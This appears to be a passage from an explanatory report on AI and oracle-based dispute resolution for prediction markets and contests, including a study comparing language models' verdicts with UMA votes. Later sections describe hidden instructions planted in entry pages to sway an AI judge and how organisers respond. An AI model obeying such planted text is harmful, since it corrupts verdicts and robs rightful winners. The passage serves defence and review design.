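UMA's voters can more easily avoid being misled by a manipulated page, because they can consult other sources and a challenger can explain what is wrong with the page. But the market's rules may restrict them to one source. EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* describes a market on whether bitcoin will move out of its inventor's wallets. The market counts only wallets that the data company Arkham labels as the inventor's. If someone tampered with a label, every voter who followed the rules would rely on the false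 label.

These terms may change. OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* (2026) covers a contract that links a newer version of Polymarket's markets to UMA. Administrators can use the contract to adjust bonds and challenge periods and to restrict who may propose. The auditors found that raising the minimum challenge period could leave UMA unable to settle some markets. UMA has since fixed this problem, but the contract still sets no limit on how long a case can stay open.

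### Language models on UMA disputes

In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) tested whether models could replace the token holders. They gave five models 259 disputed Polymarket questions that had since been resolved, and told the models to search only for information from before UMA's decision. They had each model answer three times and used its majority answer.

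| Model | Agreement with UMA's result | Same answer all three times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.58% | 87.64% |
| Qwen Max | 89.19% | 96.14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.03% | 95.75% |
| GPT-4o | 78.38% | 64.09% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 71.43% | 86.10% |

These figures measure agreement with the vote, which may have been wrong. One disputed market, with more than $200 million in trades, asked whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit before July 2025. He appeared in a dark jacket and trousers that some traders called a suit, but UMA's result was no. A model that answered yes to such a question would count as wrong in this study, though many people would agree with it. The models were also only instructed to observe the time limit, so they may have found later reports of the result.

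A model that agrees with the vote 90 percent of the time could be useful as a second opinion, especially if a person reviews the cases where they differ. It would be a poor final judge, because it reads web pages that traders may have altered, and the study did not test manipulated pages.

Wen and colleagues also asked four models to predict from a market's rules whether anyone would dispute it. Half of the 1,098 test markets had been disputed, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The models were right 40 to 57 percent of the time. A platform therefore can't rely on a model to predict before trading opens which markets will need human review.

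### What a reviewer needs to see

A person who receives only the score and the model's analysis can do little more than approve them. To review a contest entry properly, the person needs:

- the saved page as a browser displays it, next to the extracted text, with the differences marked
- the full prompt that each model received
- the guidelines and the hash that identifies their version
- every vote and score, including those of the minority, with the name of each model
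- the results of the detector and the output checks

All reviewers of a case should have the same material. Since May 2025, UMA's voting app has displayed Polymarket's clarifications of a market's rules, so voters no longer have to find them elsewhere.

Reviewers may defer to the model even with all this material. Kota cites a study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations from an AI system made people more likely to accept its advice, whether or not it was right. People and the system together were no more accurate with explanations than with confidence scores alone. The reviewer should therefore score the entry before seeing the model's score or analysis, then open the rest of the record and explain any difference.

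To measure how often reviewers defer to the model, the organiser can add a few cases with known wrong verdicts to the queue and count how many the reviewers correct. Reviewers should not paste an entry into a chatbot for a summary, because any hidden text in it would reach another model.

### After a confirmed manipulation

A hidden instruction may not have changed the verdict, and a rival rather than the entrant may have written it. The organiser should first freeze the payment and preserve the page, prompt and votes, then rejudge the entry several times with and without the suspicious text. The freeze should cover other entries only if they could have the same problem. To limit abuse, a freeze should need two people's approval and expire after a set time.

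The next step is to decide the case again from clean material. If the page contained hidden text, the clean material is the visible page without the injection. If the page contained a false claim, someone has to check that claim against an independent source. People who did not take part in the first decision should make the new one, and they should judge the work separately from any penalty for cheating.

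One manipulated entry is often a sign of others. The organiser should search all saved pages and descriptions for the same or similar wording, and review entries from linked accounts and the same website. The search has to go back to when the weakness first appeared, not just to when someone noticed it. If the manipulation was in the guidelines, every verdict made under that version is in doubt, and the organiser has to judge those entries again.

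The developer should then fix the channel the attack text came through, add the case to the test set, and test the fix on different attack texts, because a filter that blocks only the sentence just found is of little use.

The organiser should notify everyone whose result may change, including entrants who lost a prize to the manipulated entry. The notice should explain what happened, which verdicts are under review and how to object. The exact attack text can stay private until the flaw is fixed, but an accused entrant has to see it to respond.

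### Verdicts that cannot be reversed

Escalating a doubtful case or correcting a wrong verdict is much easier before money moves. Once a GenLayer result is final, nobody can appeal or alter it. Even before then, if a result is reversed, the network has to recompute later transactions that may depend on the same data. On Polymarket, each winning token becomes redeemable for $1 as soon as the market resolves, so a false proposal that nobody disputes for two hours can pay out before anyone notices.

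The contest should record the verdict first and pay later. Its contract can hold the prize until the finality window and any audit have ended, with a longer delay for larger sums. The delay makes honest winners wait, and it helps only if someone examines the entries during it.

If the money has gone, the organiser can still compensate the people who lost out. In October 2026, after an attack on users' wallets, Polymarket set up a $3.9 million refund programme. According to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Says 95% of Attack-Hit Wallets Were Fully Refunded*, the company said it had fully refunded 95 percent of the affected wallets by the next afternoon, and users could ask it to reconsider the amount. A contest could similarly use a reserve to pay the rightful winner, although the Polymarket attack didn't involve a manipulated verdict. Compensating traders in a market is harder, because some will have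 sold at a loss when the false result moved the price, and their losses are difficult to calculate.

Some wrong verdicts do harm that money can't repair. A school can correct an exam grade, but the student may already have lost a university place. A conference can't give a wrongly rejected paper a slot once the event is over. When a late correction would help so little, a person should confirm the verdict before it takes effect.
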